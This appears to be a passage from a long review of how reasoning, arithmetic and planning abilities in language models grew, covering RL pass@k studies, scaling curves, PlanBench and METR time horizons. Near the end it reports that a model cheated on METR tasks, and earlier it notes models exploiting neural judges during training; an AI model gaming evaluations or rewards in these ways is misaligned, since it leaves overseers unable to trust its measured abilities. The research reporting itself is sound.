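If pretraining supplies the ability to reason and reinforcement learning only brings it out, a defender of scale might claim much of the credit. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ability was already there by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* answers is right. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, its chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 2%, a single attempt usually fails, but 256 attempts have a 99.4% chance of including at least one success.

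Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark tested when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The same pattern held for computer code and problems with images. In one run, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

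A model with 256 tries may hit the right number by accident, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the grade-school problems it had solved in less than 5% of its tries. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning. Guessing cannot explain the results on code either, since a program has to pass every test. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two competition problems. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

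Their trained models were small by commercial standards and came from modest training runs, which left open whether far more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model. Later work has found that the answer varies. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Their mathematics results mostly confirmed the earlier finding. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024.

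Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that the base and trained Qwen models used on 240 questions, with 16 solutions per question from each model. The trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its solutions followed a strategy that none of the base model's 16 solutions had used. On one programming question, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions in a text, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a faster search.

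Those strategies may not have been new. If the base model uses a strategy 2% of the time, 16 samples will miss it 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which training never adds a strategy and only changes how often the language model uses each one. That alone can increase coverage, by making a rare but useful strategy common, or reduce it, by suppressing a strategy that some problems require. Because their model assumes a fixed set of strategies, it cannot show whether much longer training would add new ones.

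The experiments so far suggest that pretraining supplies many of the solutions and reinforcement learning makes a model much more likely to produce a good one on the first attempt. So the size and quality of the base model are essential, but the gain from reinforcement learning is not an effect of scale. A person who does not know the answer cannot tell which of 256 attempts is right, which is why Cobbe and colleagues needed a checker. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts is therefore useless for almost any practical purpose.

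### How reinforcement learning scales

Developers soon began to scale reinforcement learning itself. Its compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which also gives a formula for what a developer can expect from spending more:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, the model makes 50% of the possible gain at *C*ₘ, 90% at nine times *C*ₘ and 99% at 99 times *C*ₘ.

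The formula applies to a fixed model, method and set of training problems, and extra compute can bring performance only up to *A*. To go higher, a developer has to change one of the three. In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, calculating the final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Using a larger model also raised it.

Such forecasts are more reliable in some conditions than in others. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* fitted its curves to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and correctly predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Cheng and colleagues found that curves fitted early in training predicted later results well for some mixtures of training problems and some tests, but not for others. Performance outside mathematics was especially hard to predict. When they gave Qwen and Gemma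 models the same mathematical training, it raised one model's scores and lowered the other's on many unrelated tasks.

These curves show how much the results of reinforcement learning improve with more compute once a developer has adopted it, so it still counts as a new method relative to the models of 2022.

The need for an automatic check also limits where the method works. DeepSeek used fixed rules to check mathematics and code because a neural network acting as judge is easier to exploit. During training, a model can find poor answers that the judge rates highly. For tasks without a dependable check, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred updates. It expects machines trained this way to surpass people on tasks that a program can reliably check, and considers the rest an open problem.

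## Arithmetic

Solving a mathematical problem and calculating exactly are different skills. A model can choose the right operations for a word problem and still get the multiplication wrong. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-rithmetic* that leading models still made mistakes adding two long numbers, although AI systems had by then won medals at international mathematics competitions.

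In 2022, language models were criticized for getting long sums wrong. A model's accuracy depends on how it calculates. It can write the answer directly, work through written steps first, or pass the numbers to a calculator or a program. Scale alone was enough for models to add short numbers directly, but longer calculations became reliable only when models used written steps or outside tools.

### How far size took GPT-3

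OpenAI tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each kind, with 50 worked examples in the prompt and no written steps. It gave smaller models, trained in the same way, the same test:

| Problem | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 56% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | 26% |
| Five-digit addition | under 10% | about 9% |
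| Two-digit multiplication | 7% | 29% |

Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions GPT-3 was tested on appeared in its training text, so it cannot have memorized most of its answers. Some of its mistakes came from failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was attempting the calculation. These results encouraged the prediction that scaling alone would solve arithmetic.

The same figures also support a much less hopeful forecast. Between the two models, the length of the numbers a model could add correctly half the time rose from about two digits to about three and a half. If every 13-fold increase in size adds another digit and a half, adding 20-digit numbers correctly half the time would take 11 more such increases, or a model over a trillion times as large as GPT-3. Both forecasts rest on the same two models, which are a poor basis for a trend.

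Other evidence suggested that models had not learned a general rule. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, 2022) compared accuracy on arithmetic and unit conversion with how often the terms in each question appeared in the training text. In some cases, models were over 70 points more accurate on the most common 10% of terms than on the rarest 10%. A general rule for multiplication would work equally well for common and rare numbers. The result doesn't show that the models had memorized whole sums, since they may have learned more about the common numbers.

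Even GPT-4 could not reliably multiply numbers of more than a few digits. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), Dziri and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that it multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and four-digit numbers 4% of the time.

### What one multiplication requires

At school, people work out 347 × 286 by multiplying 347 by 6, by 80 and by 200, then adding the results: 2,082 + 27,760 + 69,400 = 99,242.

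*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) describes the same calculation one digit of the answer at a time. The digits of each factor, *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ, are numbered from the right, starting at 0. Column *k* of the answer collects the products of all pairs of digits whose positions add up to *k*, so *s*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*. The carry from the column to the right is then added to *s*ₖ. The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest is the carry to the next column.

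| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7×8 + 4×6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 7×2 + 4×8 + 3×6 = 64 | 8 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| Thousands | 4×2 + 3×8 = 32 | 7 | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | 3×2 = 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

How much of this a model must do in a single step depends on how it calculates:

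- At once: carries run from right to left, but the model writes the leftmost digit first. To be sure of that 9, it needs all nine products and four carries before it writes anything. A rough estimate will not do, because rounding 347 up to 350 gives 100,100, which starts with a 1.
- In written steps: each of the lines 2,082, 27,760 and 69,400 takes three products and their carries. The model then has to add three numbers, which is easier if it first writes the running total 2,082 + 27,760 = 29,842.
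- With a calculator: the model copies 347 and 286 into a request and copies 99,242 into its answer. It computes no products or carries, but it does have to decide to use the calculator.

Carries are harder in multiplication than in addition. The carry is never more than 1 when adding two numbers, but the carries in the multiplication above were 4, 8, 7 and 3. *Close enough?* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3.5-2B on numbers of two to four digits and found that accuracy generally fell as the amount of carrying rose.

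Tokenization adds a difficulty that people don't have. GPT-3's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gave common strings of characters their own tokens, so one four-digit number might be a single token and another might be two. Some later tokenizers cut numbers into groups of three digits from the left, which turns 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 into 890 and 12. To add these numbers, a model has to line up the 7, which is its own token, with the 2 in the token 12.

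The errors of recent models fit this account. Bie and colleagues found that misaligned digits and mishandled borderline carries explained 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition mistakes, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. A borderline carry arises where a column adds up to 9 or 10. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999 but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so a difference of 1 in the last column changes every digit. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned the numbers, the error was most often exactly three places, as expected if they had slipped by one three-digit token.

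### Why ordinary training fails to find the method

A Transformer can learn to multiply without writing out intermediate steps, but the usual training does not teach it to. Bai and colleagues trained a small two-layer model on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers, giving it only questions and answers. It got about 1% of new problems right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The models learned the first digit of the answer and the last few, but never the middle ones, which depend on the most products of digits.

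They then trained the same two-layer design on examples that included written steps. After each pass through the examples, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. The resulting model wrote no steps and still got 100% of new problems right. They found that its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier tokens, where the second layer collected them.

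Bai and colleagues achieved nearly the same effect by keeping the plain questions and answers but adding a second training target, the total in each column. The two-layer model then reached 99%. The network was therefore already large enough, but training on next-token prediction alone had led it to a partial solution that small adjustments could not improve. The circuit results on reasoning do not rule out a direct answer either, because multiplying two numbers is a TC⁰ problem.

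The claim that size does not help is weaker than it seems. Bai and colleagues trained on about a thousandth of the 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers, so the ordinary method might have done better with much more data. They also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95% accuracy. But both of their remedies changed the training signal and worked in a two-layer model trained on the same 80,800 problems.

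*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that distant digits matter in multiplication only because a Transformer reads numbers in a single line. When the products are arranged in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is a good argument that multiplication itself is simple, but it helps language models less, because they have to read and write numbers as a line of text.

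### Labelling the digits

Labeling each digit with its place value can help a model that has trouble telling which digits belong together. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) trained models on the same sums written in different ways. With ordinary tokens, a model failed to learn five-digit addition, and it struggled even when each digit was a separate token. With place-value labels, which turn 32 into "3 10e1 2", it learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits.

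In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish and colleagues built the labels into the network by giving each digit a code for its position within its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their models could add 100-digit numbers, so they had learned a procedure that also worked on longer numbers.

These encodings count as engineering, and they show that part of the trouble with addition came from how developers represented numbers. But they are specialized, and the general-purpose models that Bie and colleagues tested still misaligned long numbers.

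### Written steps and calculators

Written steps help with multiplication only if each step is small enough. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a model with about 10.6 million parameters multiplied single digits correctly, kept track of the zeros, and added two numbers almost perfectly. But its training examples summed as many as nine terms on a single line, and it got none of the longer multiplications right.

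Larger models can fail at the same step. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which correctly split 62 × 79 into 558 and 4,340 but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After reinforcement learning, the model got the sum right.

Patil and colleagues asked seven models with 8 to 235 billion parameters to add up many small products, such as 6×7 + 5×3, working step by step. All seven were right every time with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30, even though any answer within 0.5% counted as correct. The limit fell in this range for every model despite a roughly thirtyfold difference in size. These older models lacked the long reasoning of newer ones.

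Reasoning models could handle much longer numbers. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng says that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits.

A model with a calculator doesn't have to do the calculation itself. Cobbe and colleagues let GPT-3 use a calculator in 2021, and from 2022 researchers also had models write short programs for an ordinary computer to run. Both count as new methods, and both rely on the explicit rules that Marcus wanted to combine with neural networks.

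Test logs from July 2026, published as *llm calculations v02*, include the same models with and without a calculator. One problem was 345,715 × 1,567,153, which is 541,788,299,395:

| Model | Without a calculator | With a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 541,935,228,195 | correct |
| GPT-4 | 541,558,726,795 | correct |
| GPT-4o mini | 541,052,195,195 | correct |

All three wrong answers have the first three digits and the last two right. The errors are in the middle digits, where Bai and colleagues found that ordinary training fails. GPT-3.5 Turbo also got 347 × 147 wrong without the calculator and right with it.

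### Results for 2025 and 2026 models

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested a range of models on 10,000 multiplications without tools. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of digits that are not zero. This "load" is 36 for two three-digit numbers without zeros, 64 for four-digit numbers and 100 for five-digit numbers. They then fitted a curve for each model's accuracy against load. For numbers without zeros, the fitted curves give these figures, except that Gemini's are its actual results:

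| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | 86% | 18% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing the two Qwen models comes closest to isolating the effect of size. The larger model has nearly eight times as many parameters and scored 54 points higher on four-digit numbers, but it still got almost every five-digit problem wrong. Accuracy fell to 50% at about 3.6 digits for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger.

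Gemini 3.1 Pro began to fail only at a load of about 360, which corresponds to two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It produced at least ten times as much text as the other models and took over an hour on a set of problems that they finished in minutes. The models come from different developers, but the length of Gemini's answers suggests that writing out steps was the main reason it could handle a higher load.

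Balter and colleagues also trained the Qwen models on about 1,000 worked examples of a single method, such as column multiplication or rounding. This made the models worse. In the smaller one, 114 answers changed between right and wrong, 113 of them to wrong. Training on the format of worked examples, without any particular method, did similar damage, so a small amount of extra training may simply disrupt what a model already does.

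*LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), shows how quickly results changed. It uses one multiplication at each of seven sizes, from 12 × 12 to a pair of nine-digit numbers. *Are LLMs any good at mental math* reports that in May 2025 models averaged 96% at two digits, 86% at three, 66% at four, 24% at six and 10% at seven. The nine-digit results from that run are unusable because the software rounded the correct answer.

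By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all seven problems right on each of five attempts. GPT-5.4 Mini got 30 of 35 right, including some at sizes where Balter and colleagues' curve puts the full GPT-5.4 near zero accuracy. The two tests probably allowed the models different amounts of reasoning. Seven fixed problems cannot establish an error rate, and the nine-digit factors, 987,654,321 and 123,456,789, are so distinctive that their product may well be in the training text.

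Long additions are a stricter test. Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 random problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. The accuracy of every model working without tools fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most were already making errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better, but Bie and colleagues doubted that scaling alone would solve the problem. Their prompt discouraged written steps, though they found no other prompt that did much better. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

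Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the addition. Its remaining errors came from not running a program or from miscopying the result.

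## Planning

In the AI field of automated planning, planning means finding a sequence of actions that turns a start state into a goal state. A state is a list of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. A program can therefore check a plan by applying its actions in order. The plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold just before it is applied and the goal holds at the end.

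The usual small example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges colored blocks on a table. It has four actions:

- Pick up a block from the table, if nothing is on it and the hand is empty.
- Unstack a block from another block, under the same conditions.
- Put down the block in the hand on the table.
- Stack the block in the hand on another block that has nothing on it.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give a problem in which a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Four actions are enough:

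| Action | Why the rules allow it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow has nothing on it, hand empty | Hand holds yellow, orange has nothing on it |
| Put down yellow | Hand holds yellow | Yellow on the table, hand empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange on the table with nothing on it, hand empty | Hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | Hand holds orange, red has nothing on it | Goal reached |

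GPT-4 also moved the red block to the table before stacking the orange one on it. Its six-action plan was valid but not the shortest. Finding the shortest plan is usually much harder than finding any valid one. Writing a convincing description of a plan is easier than either, because a reader may not notice that one step is impossible. Carrying out a long task is different because an agent that acts step by step can see the result of each action and correct its mistakes.

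### Blocksworld in disguise

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University published the first version of PlanBench in June 2022. Its main test consists of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The prompt states the rules, usually with one solved example, and a validation program checks the model's plan. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported these results:

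- GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 problems, or 1%.
- Text-davinci-002, the tuned version of GPT-3, solved 41, or 6.8%.
- BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, solved 4 of 250, or 1.6%.
- Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were the shortest possible.

Neither version of GPT-3 solved any problem with five blocks. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, found the shortest plan in about 0.15 seconds per problem.

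GPT-4 did better in a follow-up from the same group, also titled *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), solving 210 of the 600 problems (35%) without being shown a solved example. Chain-of-thought prompting brought no significant gain, although it had greatly improved large models' scores on grade-school math.

The researchers then changed the names. In one disguised version, which *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists in full, picking up a block became "attack", unstacking became "feast", and a block on top of another "craves" it. A second version used random strings. GPT-4 solved 1 of 600 problems with the misleading words and none with the random strings. From this collapse the group inferred that the model was retrieving plans, not making them:

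1. Renaming changes nothing in the structure of a problem, and a classical planner, which searches through possible actions, is unaffected.
2. A system that worked from the stated rules would therefore solve the disguised problems about as often as the plain ones.
3. GPT-4 went from 210 successes to 1.
4. Its successes must therefore have depended on familiar words, which let it adapt plans from its training text.

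Text-davinci-002 also failed on many problems it had just solved when the researchers replaced the worked example in the prompt with a different one. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes training a model on planning problems. The model solved no disguised Blocksworld problems, and it tended to ignore the new rules and write actions from the original game.

Step 2 is the weak point, because familiar words also help someone who is reasoning. The 50 people had taken only the plain version, so nobody knew how they would have done on the version that used words like "attack" and "feast". Still, mild confusion can't explain a fall from 210 to 1. The 2023 paper covered only models without special training in planning, and Valmeekam and colleagues saw no reason in principle why a Transformer trained directly on sequences of actions could not complete plans accurately.

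### Reasoning models against classical planners

In September 2024, Valmeekam et al. tested OpenAI's o1. Until then, the best score on plain Blocksworld had been 62.6%, from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The Decoder reported that o1 scored 97.8%, and 52.8% on the version with misleading words, where conventional models failed almost completely. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, also by Valmeekam et al., found that o1's queries were expensive and unpredictable in price, and showed that spending the same money on extra computation in other ways could work just as well.

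PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are small, with at most 5 blocks and solutions of at most 16 actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), a study since extended to newer models, used a much harder test. It had 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, elevator control, planetary rovers and package delivery. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 actions.

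The models received the rules and the problem in PDDL, the planning field's formal notation, along with solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt and no tools. A validation program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, two of them winners at the 2023 competition, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. They repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string.

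| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the classical planners, but not in every domain. It solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the rover problems, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 actions.

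Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with random names. Its reasoning showed that it consistently recognized four of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, so it may still have drawn on training text. It never recognized the other four. Its score fell by 7 in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others, so recognition cannot explain most of its success. The model counts as planning under the test that Kambhampati's group devised to expose retrieval.

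The comparison does not measure efficiency. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. A classical planner is usually the better choice for a problem already written in PDDL. A language model is more useful when the problem is described in ordinary language and someone would first have to translate it into PDDL.

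### Size or training

GPT-4.1 scored 20 with ordinary names and 0 with random ones, while GPT-5 scored 205 and 152. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. OpenAI has not published either model's size, but SemiAnalysis reports that the GPT-5 series shares GPT-4o's base model. If so, a larger pretraining run did not produce the jump.

Before reasoning models, scores on plain Blocksworld rose from 1% for GPT-3 to 35% for GPT-4 and 62.6% for Llama 3.1. Scale probably contributed, but so did instruction tuning, and PlanBench had been public since 2022, so some of its problems may have been in the training text. Results on the disguised problems are more informative, and they give no evidence that scale was improving models' ability to solve them. Conventional models stayed near zero on these problems from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1, and GPT-4.1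 solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' renamed problems.

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It tested DeepSeek's R1 alongside V3, which shares its base model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. The problems add constraints to familiar planning puzzles, such as a door that must stay locked throughout. Models without reasoning typically failed to find even a valid plan once there was more than one constraint, while reasoning models frequently found the shortest plan for problems with a few constraints. The test included no small model, so it can't show whether the benefit of reasoning depends on model size. Written reasoning probably helps so much because whether an action is legal depends on the state produced by earlier actions.

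### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked how close a model comes to the shortest. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems in which it had to dig certain blocks out of separate towers and stack them. They chose the layouts so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

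*C* = Σ 2·depth(*b*) + 2(*T* − 1)

Here *T* is the number of blocks in the goal tower and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of block *b* at the start. Removing each covering block takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block above the bottom one. In the PlanBench example, one block covers the orange block and none covers the red one, so *C* = 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 4.

Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 goal blocks. With a 60-second limit, LAMA and a planner that guarantees shortest plans failed at about 25. When the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks or tables, Gemini still found shortest plans but began to fail at about 90 goal blocks.

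The paper describes this as near-perfect precision, which seems inconsistent with its own figures. In the series with growing numbers of goal blocks, the model produced a valid plan for about 58% of the problems and a shortest plan for only 21%. When each tower held two goal blocks, the share of shortest plans fell to 10%, and valid plans were 25–35% longer than necessary. The standard layouts also favor the model, because each tower can be cleared separately and a short program could apply the formula directly. The classical planners searched without this information. Corrêa and colleagues still credit classical planners with a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans in general.

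When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, however long that plan was. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works through the problem one step at a time, which fits the theory of why written steps help.

### Where reasoning models still fail

More constraints make planning much harder. OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of Blocksworld problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 10% with seven and none with ten. Mantenoglou and colleagues describe errors that are often basic, such as having the agent pick up a box it is not facing or failing to account for a door in the way.

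Kambhampati's group found that an early version of o1 solved only 10–12% of ordinary puzzles in Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced the game to a straight corridor with one box and one goal, so that the solution is the same move repeated the right number of times. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B all became much less accurate once the solution passed about 25 moves.

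The researchers attribute the failures to counting errors. A model with a 2% chance of losing its place at each square would succeed 60% of the time at 25 squares and 13% of the time at 100. LeCun cites this kind of compounding as an argument against language models in general. In a further experiment that supports the counting explanation, GPT-5-mini could describe the corridor in PDDL and pass it to a planning program, which makes no illegal moves. It still failed on many long corridors because it had often described a corridor of the wrong length.

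Monti and colleagues' evidence does not support their conclusion that more reasoning at answering time will not overcome these limits without changes to the models' design. The models were small or already dated, and the corridors were drawn as rows of identical characters, which tokens represent badly. In PDDL, where every object has a name, GPT-5 could write plans of hundreds of actions. The experiment shows a weakness in reading the puzzle more than a limit on planning.

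Recent models can also do badly on modest problems written in ordinary formats. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, include runs from June to September 2026 on problems whose shortest plans averaged about nine actions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 54% and GPT-6 Sol 52%, averaged over four styles of prompt. Across all eight models, success averaged 58% with PDDL prompts and 16% with plain English prompts that gave no example, whereas in 2023 GPT-4 had solved about twice as many problems in English as in PDDL. Armony and colleagues discarded about a third of their runs because the model timed out or produced no readable plan, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

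Even so, the prompt format cannot explain every failure. In a domain about pointing satellites, 97% of GPT-6 Sol's plans followed the rules, but only 39% reached the goal.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known argument that reasoning models cannot really plan is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They gave models puzzles and raised the difficulty step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high on easy versions but fell to zero as the puzzles got harder. Past a certain difficulty, the models also wrote less reasoning, when one would expect more.

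Critics replied that the test itself caused much of the collapse. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could solve them. The Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move within a token limit, which was about 64,000 for two of the models. At the 47 tokens per action that Gemini used in Blocksworld, 10 disks would take about 48,000 tokens and 11 disks about 96,000. A model near its limit may sensibly stop early. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, models solved much larger versions.

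These replies explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not all the other failures. Models that could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi went wrong after a handful in river crossings, including solvable ones. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so familiarity probably helped, as it did in plain Blocksworld. But later results count against the paper's broader suggestion that reasoning models break down at a fixed level of complexity. Monti and colleagues found that reasoning grew steadily with the length of the corridor, and GPT-5's plan of 1,729 actions is longer than the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks.

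### A different kind of system

Kambhampati accepted that o1 was a real advance but did not think it refuted the earlier work. His group's *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) describes older models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner, a fundamentally different system. If that is right, o1 is not a language model in the earlier sense, and the claim that language models cannot plan stands.

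This is a fair description of how the models are trained and how they answer. It matches the definition of a new method used here, and it fits the evidence that conventional models made almost no progress on disguised problems. It is less convincing as a description of the model itself, because DeepSeek built R1 from an ordinary base model, keeping the same network and still producing one token at a time. Someone who predicted in 2022 that language models would need a separate planning program or an explicit world model would not have expected more training of the same network to be enough.

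The distinction does not justify every version of the original position. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced its 245 valid plans without tools or an outside checker. This counts against the 2024 argument by Kambhampati and colleagues, as Bohnet and colleagues summarize it, that language models can help a planner but cannot produce correct plans on their own because they lack an internal model of the world. Still, nothing guarantees that a model's plan is valid, and anyone who relies on one should check it with a program like the one Corrêa and colleagues used.

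### Long tasks

Most practical work does not come with a complete list of rules. A programmer fixing a bug runs the code, reads the error and revises the plan. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's first study, the researchers paid people to attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours. The horizon had doubled about every seven months.

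A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily work reliably for two hours. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate but only about one hour at 80%.

Time horizons have grown faster since developers began training models to reason. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Scale and instruction tuning also helped earlier, when the horizon rose from about 9 seconds for GPT-3 to 4 or 5 minutes for GPT-4, but these figures don't separate their effects. The figures cover software and research tasks, where the computer often gives quick feedback.

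METR's updated task set, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), already had few tasks that the newest models could not complete, which makes those models hard to measure. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these numbers robust.

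## Checking its own answers

A program can check a Blocksworld plan, but most questions come without such a program, and often the only available check is for the model to reread its own work. Models were bad at this self-verification in 2022. Other ways of catching mistakes are easy to confuse with it:

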